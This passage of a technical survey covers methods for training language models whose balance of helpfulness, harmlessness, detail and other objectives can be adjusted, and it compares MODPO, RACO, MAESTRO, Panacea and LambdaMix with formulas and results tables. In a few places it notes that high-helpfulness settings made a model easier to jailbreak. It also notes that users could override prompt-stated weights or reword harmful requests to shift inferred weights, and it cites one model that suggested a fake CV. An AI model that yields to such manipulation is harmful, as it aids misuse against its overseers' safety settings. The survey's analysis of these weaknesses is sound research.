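The control clearly works. But the overall score of 7.69 that Guo and colleagues report for their method averages the best figure in each column, which assumes that someone picks the right setting for each test. Individually, the three settings average between 5.92 and 6.71, and the best competing method trained on the same data also averages 6.71. The second row matters most for safety, because a user who requests maximum helpfulness gets a model that is easier to jailbreak than one trained with ordinary DPO.

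### Changing the DPO loss

Conditional fine-tuning imitates responses, good and bad. DPO learns from comparisons instead, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended it to several objectives in a method called MODPO. The derivation follows that of DPO, with the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$ in place of the single reward. Zhou and colleagues solve for the reward $r_k$ of one objective and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons on that objective, which leaves the loss

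$$-\log\sigma\bigg(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\sum_{i\neq k} w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\bigg)$$

As in DPO, $s(y)=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The sum is a margin that accounts for the other objectives, computed with reward models trained beforehand. With a single objective, the margin vanishes and the loss reduces to DPO's.

Suppose the comparisons concern detail, and the technical warfarin answer scores 1 point higher than the plain one on detail but 2 points lower on plainness. The loss is lowest when $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ equals $w_{\text{detail}} - 2\,w_{\text{plain}}$. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2 this is 0.4, so training should raise the technical answer's odds above those of the reference model. At equal weights it is −0.5, so training should lower them. A network that does not receive the weights as input cannot do both. MODPO treats the weights as constants in the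 loss, so each setting requires a separate training run and produces a separate model. The reward models can be reused, however, and Zhou and colleagues report using about a third of the computing resources of reinforcement learning.

A cruder alternative, DPO loss weighting, needs no reward models. It computes an ordinary DPO loss for each objective and takes the weighted average. Suppose two objectives each have one label for the same pair of responses but favour different responses, and the first objective has weight $w$. The average loss is then lowest at $s(y_1)-s(y_2)=\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, where $y_1$ is the response that the first objective favours. At $w=0.8$ this difference is 1.39, whether $y_1$ is slightly or far more detailed. Weighting losses therefore differs from weighting rewards, and Zhou and colleagues treat loss weighting as an approximation.

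Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *COS-DPO*, use this weighted loss to train a single preference-conditioned policy. At each training step they draw new weights at random and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, \mathcal{L}_i\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, w)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the DPO loss on the comparisons for objective $i$. To feed the weights into a language model, small networks convert them into a mask that rescales eight trainable vectors, which the model reads before the prompt.

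On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 entries with two objectives, a conditioned 7-billion-parameter version of the Alpaca model had a hypervolume of 0.1689, compared with 0.1687 for separately trained models, and took 9% as long to train. With the much smaller GPT-2, the hypervolume was 0.1942 for the conditioned model and 0.1767 for the separately trained ones. These hypervolumes were calculated from the loss on held-out comparisons, not from generated answers, so they show that one network can learn many rankings at once but not that its answers are as good as those of separately trained models.

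The KL penalty is also adjustable after training. To act as if $\beta$ had been $a$ times as large, Ren and colleagues mix the two models' scores, which for a language model are log-probabilities:

$$\log \pi_{a\beta} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{a}\Big)\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{a}\log\pi_{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Doubling $\beta$ puts the new model halfway between the reference model and the trained one. This adjustment was demonstrated on a search-ranking task.

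### Choosing which examples to learn from

Both approaches so far use the whole dataset, but Gu and colleagues argue that most of it hinders training. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 dialogue prompts with responses, most responses have middling scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and few score high on either. Their method, ParetoHqD, discards the middling examples. It keeps the examples that no other example beats on all rewards, then repeats the search on the rest until it has enough. For each preference, it then selects the 100 examples closest to the ray representing that preference and fine-tunes Llama-2 7B on them for 200 steps.

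Training on 100 examples risks overfitting, so the method adds a second stage. For two objectives, three of the models (one for each extreme and one for equal weights) answer 10,000 prompts from the dataset. The method filters these answers the same way, then trains each model on 50 of them.

Gu and colleagues also compared several earlier methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, which gives a later ranking of Rewards-in-Context and MODPO:

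| Method | Settings tested | Hypervolume | GPU hours | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 0.753 | 56 | 7% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 0.633 | 132 | 42% |
| MODPO | 5 | 0.507 | 514 | 14% |
| Separate reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.378 | 2,273 | 35% |

An answer counted as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times. Two methods that combine experts had lower hypervolumes than any of these methods, at about 0.36. On summarization, ParetoHqD again had the best front, while the results of Rewards-in-Context bunched together and left parts of the front empty.

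The ranking isn't fully fair, because MODPO and reinforcement learning had only five settings to cover the front. The low collapse rate has little to do with rays and seems to come from using a small set of good examples. When Gu and colleagues instead picked the 100 examples with the highest weighted sum and ran only the first stage of training, 6.7% of answers collapsed, compared with 6.1% for selection by ray. The ray did help with variety, since selection by weighted sum took no examples from the dent in a subset of HH-RLHF that they constructed to have a dented front.

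ParetoHqD still produces one model per preference, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It is also less offline than its description suggests, since generating the new answers accounts for about 84% of its computation.

### Correcting gradients that conflict

A training method can keep difficult examples and change how the model learns from them. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the gradient of a loss is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. With two objectives, a step against the weighted average of their gradients can lower one loss while raising the other.

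Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, address this with a method called RACO. It computes a DPO gradient $g_i$ for each objective and the weighted average $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$. It then looks for a mixture of the gradients, $G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$, that favours the objective least well served by $g_0$. The coefficients $p_i$ are non-negative, sum to one, and minimize

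$$G_p \cdot g_0 + \kappa\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The next step is to clip each coefficient so that it does not exceed the user's weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$. With the clipped mixture $\tilde G_p=\sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$, the model moves against

$$g_0 + \kappa\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G_p}{\|\tilde G_p\|}$$

For a model with two parameters, gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,1)$, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average gradient is $(0.7, 0.2)$. A small step against it raises the second loss. With $\kappa=0.4$, the corrected direction is about $(0.57, 0.46)$, and a small step against it lowers both losses.

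Clipping matters when the correction mixes objectives. If the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, clipping changes the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.2, so the first objective, which has the larger weight, dominates the correction again. In the two-parameter example, the whole correction goes to the second objective, so clipping shortens $\tilde G_p$ without changing its direction, and the rescaling in the formula undoes the shortening.

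Chen and colleagues tested RACO on Reddit summaries with Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B, using 92,858 pairs labelled for quality and conciseness (the shorter summary wins). In 60% of the pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one. No update can lower both losses on a single such pair, so improvement on both objectives has to come from the other pairs or from a better balance across many pairs. They compared RACO with DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another offline method that needs no reward model. On held-out pairs, RACO had the best trade-off front for both models. With a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved Llama's preference for the higher-quality summary, but only RACO also improved its preference for the shorter one.

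They then trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on BeaverTails, a safety dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 compared the answers, prioritizing harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons against the two competing methods. At equal weights, its win rate ranged from 47% to 71% and fell below half in three of eight match-ups. The reported percentages all match fractions of 166, which suggests that the test was small and that differences of a few points mean little.

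At high weights on harmlessness, RACO was slightly less harmless than its competitors and much more helpful. This follows from its correction, which protects whichever objective is losing in the trade-off. The correction helps when the user has given safety too little weight, but it also shifts the model toward helpfulness when the user has put safety first.

The theory doesn't explain why RACO's fronts are better. Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which the method converges is a critical point of the weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. Plain loss weighting targets the same points, so the advantage must come from the path training takes or from where it stops. Chen and colleagues also chose $\kappa$ separately for different model families, with values from 0.4 to 0.8. Like MODPO, RACO trains a new model for every setting of the weights.

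### Combinations that the data do not contain

Suppose a dataset on drug interactions contains only refusals, which are safe but have no detail, and detailed answers that invent a change to the warfarin dose. The hospital doctor wants an answer that is both safe and detailed, but the dataset has none.

None of these methods can reliably learn an answer that is missing from the dataset. With Rewards-in-Context, the doctor can request the highest score on both objectives, but the model was never trained on that combination. It might refuse or invent a dose. It might also answer well, since Yang and colleagues saw some potential for conditional models to extrapolate to higher scores, but no training example makes this likely. The DPO-based methods learn only how to rank refusals against dangerous answers. ParetoHqD has no suitable example to select.

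*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which fixed comparisons are enough to learn one policy that serves several parties. A party is a person or group whose labels are kept separate in the dataset. Each party's reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$ plus a constant, where $\phi$ lists features of the response and $\theta$ is how much the party values each one. A comparison between two responses therefore gives information only about $\theta\cdot\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)$.

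In the drug example, let the two features be safety and detail. A refusal is $(1,0)$, a dangerous detailed answer is $(0,1)$, and the missing safe, detailed answer is $(1,1)$. Every comparison has the feature difference $(1,-1)$, so the data show only how much more the doctor values safety than detail. Adding the same amount to both values changes no predicted choice, so no number of these comparisons can determine whether a safe, detailed answer is better than a refusal.

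The coverage condition rules this out. It requires the matrix

$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^{\!\top}\Big]$$

to have only positive eigenvalues, which means that the comparisons vary in every direction of feature space. In the example the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the zero belongs to the direction $(1,1)$, exactly where the missing answer lies.

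Coverage is also a matter of degree. Zhong, Gao and colleagues measure it for the best policy $\pi^*$ with the coefficient

$$C^*=\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\phi(x,\pi^*(x))\big\|$$

using each party's own data for $\Sigma$ and taking the largest value over the parties. With high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(q^2+\frac{d\,q^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

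Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, $M$ is the number of parties, $d$ is the number of features, $q$ is the number of underlying dimensions the parties' values share, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Because the parties share dimensions, data from one party help estimate the values of another.

If comparisons between refusals and safe, detailed answers are added, $C^*$ is about 3.2 when they make up half the data and about 20 when they make up 1%. Reaching the same bound takes about 40 times as many comparisons in the second case. Zhong, Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows in proportion to the limit on $C^*$, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the effect of poor coverage.

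### Pessimism about poorly covered answers

Their algorithm handles thin coverage through pessimism. It first estimates each party's $\theta$ and builds a confidence set around the estimate, a region that very probably contains the true value. It then judges every policy by the worst welfare that any $\theta$ in the set allows, and selects the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta\,\in\,\text{confidence set}} J_\theta(\pi)$$

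Here $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the parties' collective welfare, such as the average or the lowest of their expected rewards.

Suppose the estimated reward is 0.6 ± 0.05 for a refusal and 0.8 ± 0.4 for a detailed answer. The second margin is larger because only a few comparisons include detailed answers. An optimizer that uses the estimates alone chooses the detailed answer. The pessimistic optimizer subtracts the margins first, so it compares 0.55 with 0.4 and chooses the refusal. In a second version of the method, which counts comparisons for each pair of answers directly, this discount is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

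Pessimism protects against rewards that look high only by chance, but it also keeps the policy close to what the data contain. If the good answer is rare in the data, a pessimistic model may keep refusing. The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO has a similar effect but is less precise, because its strength doesn't depend on how many comparisons support a particular reward.

The guarantees do not transfer directly to adjustable language models. Zhong, Gao and colleagues learn one policy that weights every party equally, and they assume rewards are linear in known features. In their simulation with rewards, every party compares all eight alternatives with a reference answer in every situation, so coverage is good by design. An adjustable policy has a different best behaviour for each $w$, and the dataset presumably needs to cover all of them well. For example, a dataset of mostly plain answers could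 support the patient's setting well but the doctor's badly.

### Where fixed data are enough

A fixed dataset is enough to train an adjustable model when its responses already vary in the trait users want to control. Length is the clearest example. In RACO, a model's summaries became more concise without losing quality. COS-DPO also uses fixed data to train one network that responds to many settings, although the evidence that this works comes from losses on preference comparisons.

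For harder combinations, developers tend to go beyond the fixed dataset. SteerLM, Rewards-in-Context and ParetoHqD all include a stage in which a partly trained model writes new responses. In Rewards-in-Context, training on fixed data alone already gave a considerable front, and two rounds of new responses were used to try to fill in the sparse region near its edge. These responses improved the front, and the second stage of ParetoHqD also improved its front. This approach can only work if the model sometimes produces the missing combination and the reward models can detect it. Huang and colleagues address the same shortage by rewriting prompts to create questions that have a safe and helpful answer.

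None of these adjustable methods includes a safety budget $\tau$. They treat harmlessness as one more quality to trade off against the others, and their results reflect this. Guo and colleagues' model became easier to jailbreak at its most helpful setting, and Chen and colleagues released only the RACO models they had found to be safe. Deleting every harmful response from the data would not create a safety limit either, because a user could still request a low harmlessness score and the model would have no examples of how to respond.

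## Training one adjustable model on its own fresh responses

Online training gives an adjustable model feedback on the answers it actually produces at each setting. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw preference weights $w$ at random.
2. Generate responses from the model, with $w$ as part of its input.
3. Score each response on every objective.
4. Update the model so that responses with a higher weighted score become more likely at that $w$.

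Over many prompts and many draws, this loop pursues

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which training draws its weights. If one round draws 0.9 for detail and 0.1 for plainness, the model writes several answers to the warfarin question at that setting, and the update favours the technical ones. A later round may draw 0.2 and 0.8 for the same question and favour the plain ones. Only a model that responds to $w$ can do well in both rounds.

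### Learning from the winner, or from winner and loser

The simplest update trains the model to imitate its best responses. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Directional Preference Alignment. The method samples several responses from the model for each prompt and setting, keeps the one with the highest weighted score, and fine-tunes the model on the responses it keeps. The fine-tuned model then generates the next batch, and the cycle repeats.

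The setting is a direction, a list of numbers whose squares sum to one. The numbers can be negative, so a setting of (0.8, −0.6) favors more helpfulness and less verbosity. Suppose three answers score 70, 60 and 40 on helpfulness and 60, 30 and 10 on verbosity. Their weighted totals are 20, 30 and 26, so training keeps the second answer. At (1, 0), verbosity has no weight, so training keeps the first.

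Ranking real responses avoids a weakness of SteerLM, in which users request particular scores. Wang and colleagues point out that a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1 may be impossible, and that a model asked for one may respond unpredictably. The top-ranked response is always possible because it already exists. But imitating only that response discards whatever the model could have learned from the others.

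*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which also trains on the lower-scoring response. The method writes the weights into the prompt as plain text, samples two responses, and labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred. It then applies the ordinary DPO loss to the pair. The reward models are given the user's question without the weights, so they can't reward a response for merely mentioning them.

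The label records which response won but not by how much. If the technical answer scores 1 point higher on detail and 2 points lower on plainness, it wins whenever the weight on detail is above two thirds. It leads by 0.1 at a weight of 0.7 and by 0.7 at a weight of 0.9, but the label is the same. The model can learn to behave differently at these two weights only from other pairs, in which the winner changes between 0.7 and 0.9.

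The method therefore depends on how varied the starting model's responses are. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B with small add-on matrices, its results stayed bunched together even after four passes through the data. They attribute this to their setting rather than to the method, since Gupta and colleagues had trained all the parameters of a different model, Google's PaLM 2.

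In the original experiments, on dialogue and summarization, MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, Rewards-in-Context and merged reinforcement learning experts. Merged experts trained with online DPO scored higher on each single objective but had worse trade-offs at intermediate weightings. MO-ODPO also beat every competitor when Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the responses. Its lead was smallest over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the training loop the two methods share rather than from the DPO loss.

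In one example, a user asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, MO-ODPO advised against it and listed the risks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning suggested writing a fake CV.

### Asking for rewards that match the weights

A high weighted score does not guarantee good control, as the model that ignored the weights and scored 0.75 on everything showed. He and colleagues therefore train for both in their method, MOC. It puts the weights into the prompt after special markers and adds a penalty to the weighted score:

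$$\max\Big(0,\;\tfrac{1}{N}\big\|\bar r(w)-w\big\|^2-\phi\Big)$$

Here $\bar r(w)$ is the list of average rewards at setting $w$, and $\phi$ is a tolerance. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is zero when the average rewards are close to 0.8 and 0.2. At each step, the method rebalances the weighted score and the penalty to look for an update that improves both.

The penalty compares each reward directly with its weight. If a model earned 0.9 on both objectives with both weights at 0.5, the squared difference would be 0.16, and if the tolerance were below that, the penalty would push both rewards down. The target also makes sense only if the rewards are on a scale comparable with the weights.

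He and colleagues measured control with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the results are in exactly the same order as the weights. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context. But five separately trained models also scored 1.00, and merged experts scored 1.00 and 0.96, so this test is easy to pass. The methods differed more in hypervolume. MOC reached 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for the best competitor, and 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.3. MOC was trained on 11 fixed settings and showed no obvious loss of quality at others.

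### Which weights to practise on

The loop draws its weights from a distribution $p$, and the choice of $p$ can determine whether the control works at all. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to one. Its symmetric form has a single parameter, $a$. With two objectives, $a=1$ makes every split equally likely, a larger $a$ makes near-equal splits more likely, and a smaller $a$ makes extreme splits more likely. Either objective gets a weight below 0.2 in about 4% of draws at $a=5$, 40% at $a=1$ and 59% at $a=0.5$.

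A model trained mostly on weights near the middle can do well while nearly ignoring them. Gupta and colleagues saw this in summarization, where a large $a$ produced nearly the same kind of summary at every setting. Training mostly on extreme weights may instead teach the model two kinds of answer and nothing in between. In their dialogue experiments, a small $a$ produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. Their best values of $a$ were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarization.

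Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal within one dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, when they trained with $a$ at 0.5, 1 and 5. Of the three values, $a=5$ gave the best results for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Lowering $a$ to 0.5 restored the front. The best value therefore depended on the pair of objectives, which makes it hard to choose in advance.

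### MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues' solution, MAESTRO, lets training choose the weights. An adversary adjusts the Dirichlet distribution toward settings where the model scores badly, while the model learns to score well on whatever the adversary draws:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{a_1,\dots,a_N}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(a_1,\dots,a_N)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\bar r_i(w)\Big]$$

The argument for this is that an average can hide poor performance on a small share of draws. Suppose 90% of draws fall in an easy region and 10% in a hard one. Model A scores 0.9 on the easy region and 0.1 on the hard one, while model B scores 0.8 and 0.2. A has the higher average, 0.82 to 0.74, although its score on the hard region is half of B's.

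MAESTRO writes the weights into the prompt as a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. The adversary starts from $a_1=a_2=1$. In each round, the model answers eight prompts at weights drawn from the current distribution. MAESTRO scores each answer by how it ranks within the batch on each objective, and multiplies these ranks by the weights to get a payoff $R_j$. It then computes

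$$g_i=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\big(R_j-\bar R\big)\big(\log w_{ij}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big),\qquad a_i\leftarrow a_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on objective $i$ in draw $j$, $\bar R$ is the average payoff, and $\eta$ is a step size. If answers with a high weight on humour score below average, $g_{\text{humour}}$ is negative and $a_{\text{humour}}$ rises, so later draws put more weight on humour. The model then trains with PPO on 64 prompts at weights from the updated distribution.

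Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on the BeaverTails dataset with LLaMA-2-7B and averaged the quality scores over five runs. They compared it with Panacea, Rewards-in-Context, and two ways of merging experts (Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups).

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Worst-served preference | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Worst-served preference | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
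| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 20.12 |

For the harmless–helpful pair, training a separate model for each of 11 settings took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per model. MAESTRO covered the whole range in roughly the GPU hours needed for one setting, and its Pareto front matched or exceeded that of the separate models.

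MAESTRO's lead is much smaller on summarization, where the objectives hardly conflict. Its hypervolume was 1.478 and Bone Soups' was 1.470, a difference well within the variation between runs. Bone Soups also performed better in its worst setting than MAESTRO did in its own.

Lee and colleagues then re-scored the harmless–helpful responses with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still had the best front, but the Rewards-in-Context front fell far inside the others. Lee and colleagues think that putting target scores in the prompt ties Rewards-in-Context closely to the models that produced those scores.

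They also changed the objectives in the prompt without retraining the model. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of a front when asked to balance humour and helpfulness instead. Its scores varied over a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. Training apparently improved the model's general ability to follow a stated balance.

In direct comparisons on HH-RLHF, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, so the adversary seems to help. However, it targets the settings where the model scores lowest, which are not necessarily those where the model falls furthest short of what is achievable. When two objectives conflict, even a perfect model has its lowest weighted score at some compromise setting, so the adversary may keep selecting that setting after the model can no longer improve there.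 With two objectives, the distribution can also favor only the middle, one end or both ends, so it cannot target two separate weak points in between.

### Putting the weights into the parameters

Putting the weights in the prompt is convenient but not secure. If the model has learned to obey "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", a user might change the balance by typing a different sentence. The alternative is to have the weights change the network's parameters directly.

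Most of these methods build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction requires learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Zhong and colleagues write this correction in Panacea as a sum of simple patterns, each a column $u$ times a row $v^\top$. Eight patterns are shared, and each objective has one more, which its weight turns up or down:

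$$W(w)=W_0+\sum_{j=1}^{8}\sigma_j u_jv_j^{\top}+\gamma\sum_i w_i\,u_{8+i}v_{8+i}^{\top}$$

The strengths $\sigma_j$ of the shared patterns usually ended up between 0.01 and 0.00001, so raw weights of around 0.5 would have dominated them. Panacea therefore multiplies the weights by a scale $\gamma$ that it learns separately for each matrix. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the scale instead, every value they tried gave a much worse front.

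Conditional Language Policy (CLP) gives each objective its own copy of some parameters and mixes the copies according to the weights $w$. *Rewarded Soups* also mixes parameters, but only after training each expert separately, whereas CLP samples different weights throughout training so that the copies learn to work in combination. CLP feeds the weights into the attention layers, according to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts such methods to let users set how cautious a model is about risk. Gupta and colleagues note that CLP becomes easier to steer when the prompt also states the weights. They object that a service with many users would need extra computation to mix the parameters again for each new setting.

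### LambdaMix

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, apply the same idea to whole LoRA corrections, or adapters. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter of rank 8 per objective:

$$W(w)=W_0+\gamma\sum_i w_i B_iA_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is fixed. For each prompt, the mixed model writes eight responses. LambdaMix measures how many standard deviations each response is above or below the group's average on each objective. It then adds up these values, weighted by the same $w$ that mixed the adapters. Training makes responses with high totals more likely. Every adapter with a non-zero weight is trained on the total, so the helpfulness adapter also gets feedback on harmlessness.

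Training starts with equal weights and moves toward the extremes. It cycles through both extremes, the midpoint and one randomly chosen balance. After the first 150 of 500 updates, half of the updates put nearly all the weight on one objective and train only that objective's adapter. LambdaMix is therefore partway between joint training and merging separate experts.

Karouzos and Aletras tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF at 11 settings. They compared it with methods including a prompt-conditioned model and a hierarchical mixture of experts (HoE), which trains two experts and then a router that determines how to combine them.

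| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | | | | |
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Weights in prompt | 0.7760 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 |
| HoE | 0.7602 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 8 |
| Panacea | 0.6906 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 10 |
| Starting model | 0.6850 | 0 | 0 | – |
| **Olmo 3 7B** | | | | |
| HoE | 0.7844 | 6.11 | 6.64 | 1 |
| LambdaMix | 0.7625 | 3.74 | 4.94 | 0 |
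| Weights in prompt | 0.4402 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 10 |
| Panacea | 0.3733 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 10 |
| Starting model | 0.3669 | 0 | 0 | – |

On Qwen3.5-9B, for every setting of every competitor, some LambdaMix setting is better on both objectives. Panacea had ten reversals in 20 steps, which is what random noise would produce.

HoE wins on Olmo 3 7B, including on a second task, solving maths problems while following format rules. It used three training stages and 96,000 generated responses, while LambdaMix used one stage and 32,000 responses. The extra training may have mattered more for Olmo because it started from a much lower level.

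An experiment on Qwen3.5-9B changed one part of LambdaMix at a time. When training varied the adapter mixture but weighted the objectives equally, the helpfulness span fell from 1.93 to 0.12. When training varied the objective weights but always used the same mixture, the span was 0.14. Control over the trade-off therefore comes from training each mixture with its own objective weights.

In the same experiment, a version with both parts fixed offered almost no control, but its hypervolume was 0.8203, well above the prompt-conditioned model's 0.7760. Nearly half of LambdaMix's hypervolume lead over that model therefore does not come from adjustable weights.

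Behaviour on single questions is also less even than the averages suggest. With all the weight on harmlessness, the Qwen model refused to answer a question about manipulation techniques in marketing and scored 10.6 for harmlessness. The score fell to 5.8 at equal weights but rose to 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness, because that answer kept an ethical caveat and happened to use a milder example.

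### Prompt or parameters?

Lee and colleagues found that a prompt-conditioned model beat Panacea and merged experts by a wide margin, but the prompt gave little control in Karouzos and Aletras' tests. Some of this disagreement probably comes from how each team built its baselines. Karouzos and Aletras' prompt listed the weights next to labels such as "pku_helpfulness" without explaining the objectives. Lee and colleagues found that removing these explanations from MAESTRO's prompt reduced its coverage at the extremes. Lee and colleagues also used adapters of rank 64, compared with 8 for the prompt-conditioned model in the LambdaMix study.

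Panacea also did worse in later studies. In Zhong and colleagues' own experiments it beat merged experts and even separately trained models, but in both later studies its hypervolume was lower than that of merged experts. MOC ordered its results perfectly in He and colleagues' tests but had 10 reversals out of 20 on Qwen3.5-9B. These methods are evidently sensitive to the model and the training set-up, and a method's inventors are likely to tune it best.

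The two most relevant comparisons are missing. Karouzos and Aletras tested only the version of CLP that puts weights in the prompt, not the version that mixes parameters, which is more similar to LambdaMix. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues compared LambdaMix with MAESTRO. For now, putting weights in the prompt takes fewer resources to run and can handle new objectives without adding parameters. Mixing adapters gave wider and more orderly control in the only study that tested both methods, and users cannot change the mixture by what they type.

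### Letting the question set the weights

Most people would struggle to say whether they want a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 on detail. As Lee and colleagues describe it, Preference Orchestrator predicts the weights from each prompt, so users don't have to choose them. Karouzos and Aletras mention another method of this kind, self-guided alignment.

Inferring the weights from the prompt works when the question shows what the user needs. The frightened patient who writes "I took two tablets an hour ago, am I in danger?" probably wants a plain answer. But if the doctor and the patient both type "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?", a method that uses only the prompt must give them the same weights. Someone whose needs are unusual for their question gets the usual balance and can't adjust the weights directly. A user can also manipulate the inferred balance by phrasing a harmful request so that it looks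 like one where detail matters most.

A system can infer the weights and still leave the user in control. He and colleagues suggest a small module that translates an ordinary instruction, such as "keep it short", into weights for the model. If the interface showed these weights, the user could correct them. In another method, UserAlign, the user compares a few responses, and the system uses those comparisons to select a response from a pool.

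### What fresh responses add

In all three studies that compared them, training on fresh responses produced better fronts than Rewards-in-Context. Gupta and colleagues tracked the progress of MO-ODPO and Rewards-in-Context with similar amounts of computation. The results of Rewards-in-Context spread out early and then stopped improving. After one pass through the data, MO-ODPO had higher rewards but little spread, and further training widened its range considerably.

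These results don't isolate the effect of using fresh responses. Rewards-in-Context differs from the other methods in its loss, prompts and data, and its optional second stage also uses new responses. Zhang's single-objective experiments suggest that part of the advantage may also come from the model that labels the responses.

LambdaMix's experiment with a fixed mixture comes closer to a controlled test. The responses always came from the equal-weights mixture, whatever trade-off the update was for, and control over the trade-off almost vanished. But the updates also applied only to that mixture, so the other mixtures were not trained directly. The result shows that a model has to be trained at the settings people will use, but not whether that training could use stored responses that have been suitably re-scored.

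Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea both by reinforcement learning on new responses and by DPO on a fixed dataset, but they scored the two versions on different measures, so the results can't be compared directly. Scoring generated answers from both versions with the same held-out reward models would show more about the value of fresh sampling than another experiment showing an improvement over Rewards-in-Context.

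The case for training on fresh responses is strongest when the dataset lacks the combination of qualities a user wants, such as a safe, detailed answer about warfarin. But the reward models must then score answers unlike those they were trained on, and training will reinforce their scoring errors as readily as their correct scores.

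## Combining separately trained models or reward signals during generation

MAESTRO and LambdaMix train for all objectives together, so adding an objective usually requires more joint training. Modular methods instead train a separate component for each objective and combine the components at inference time. A developer can average the parameters of several experts, multiply their next-token probabilities, or leave the main model unchanged and steer it with small reward models.

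### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one expert per reward, all from the same starting model, and averaged their parameters $\theta_i$ using the user's weights:

$$\theta(w)=\sum_i w_i\theta_i$$

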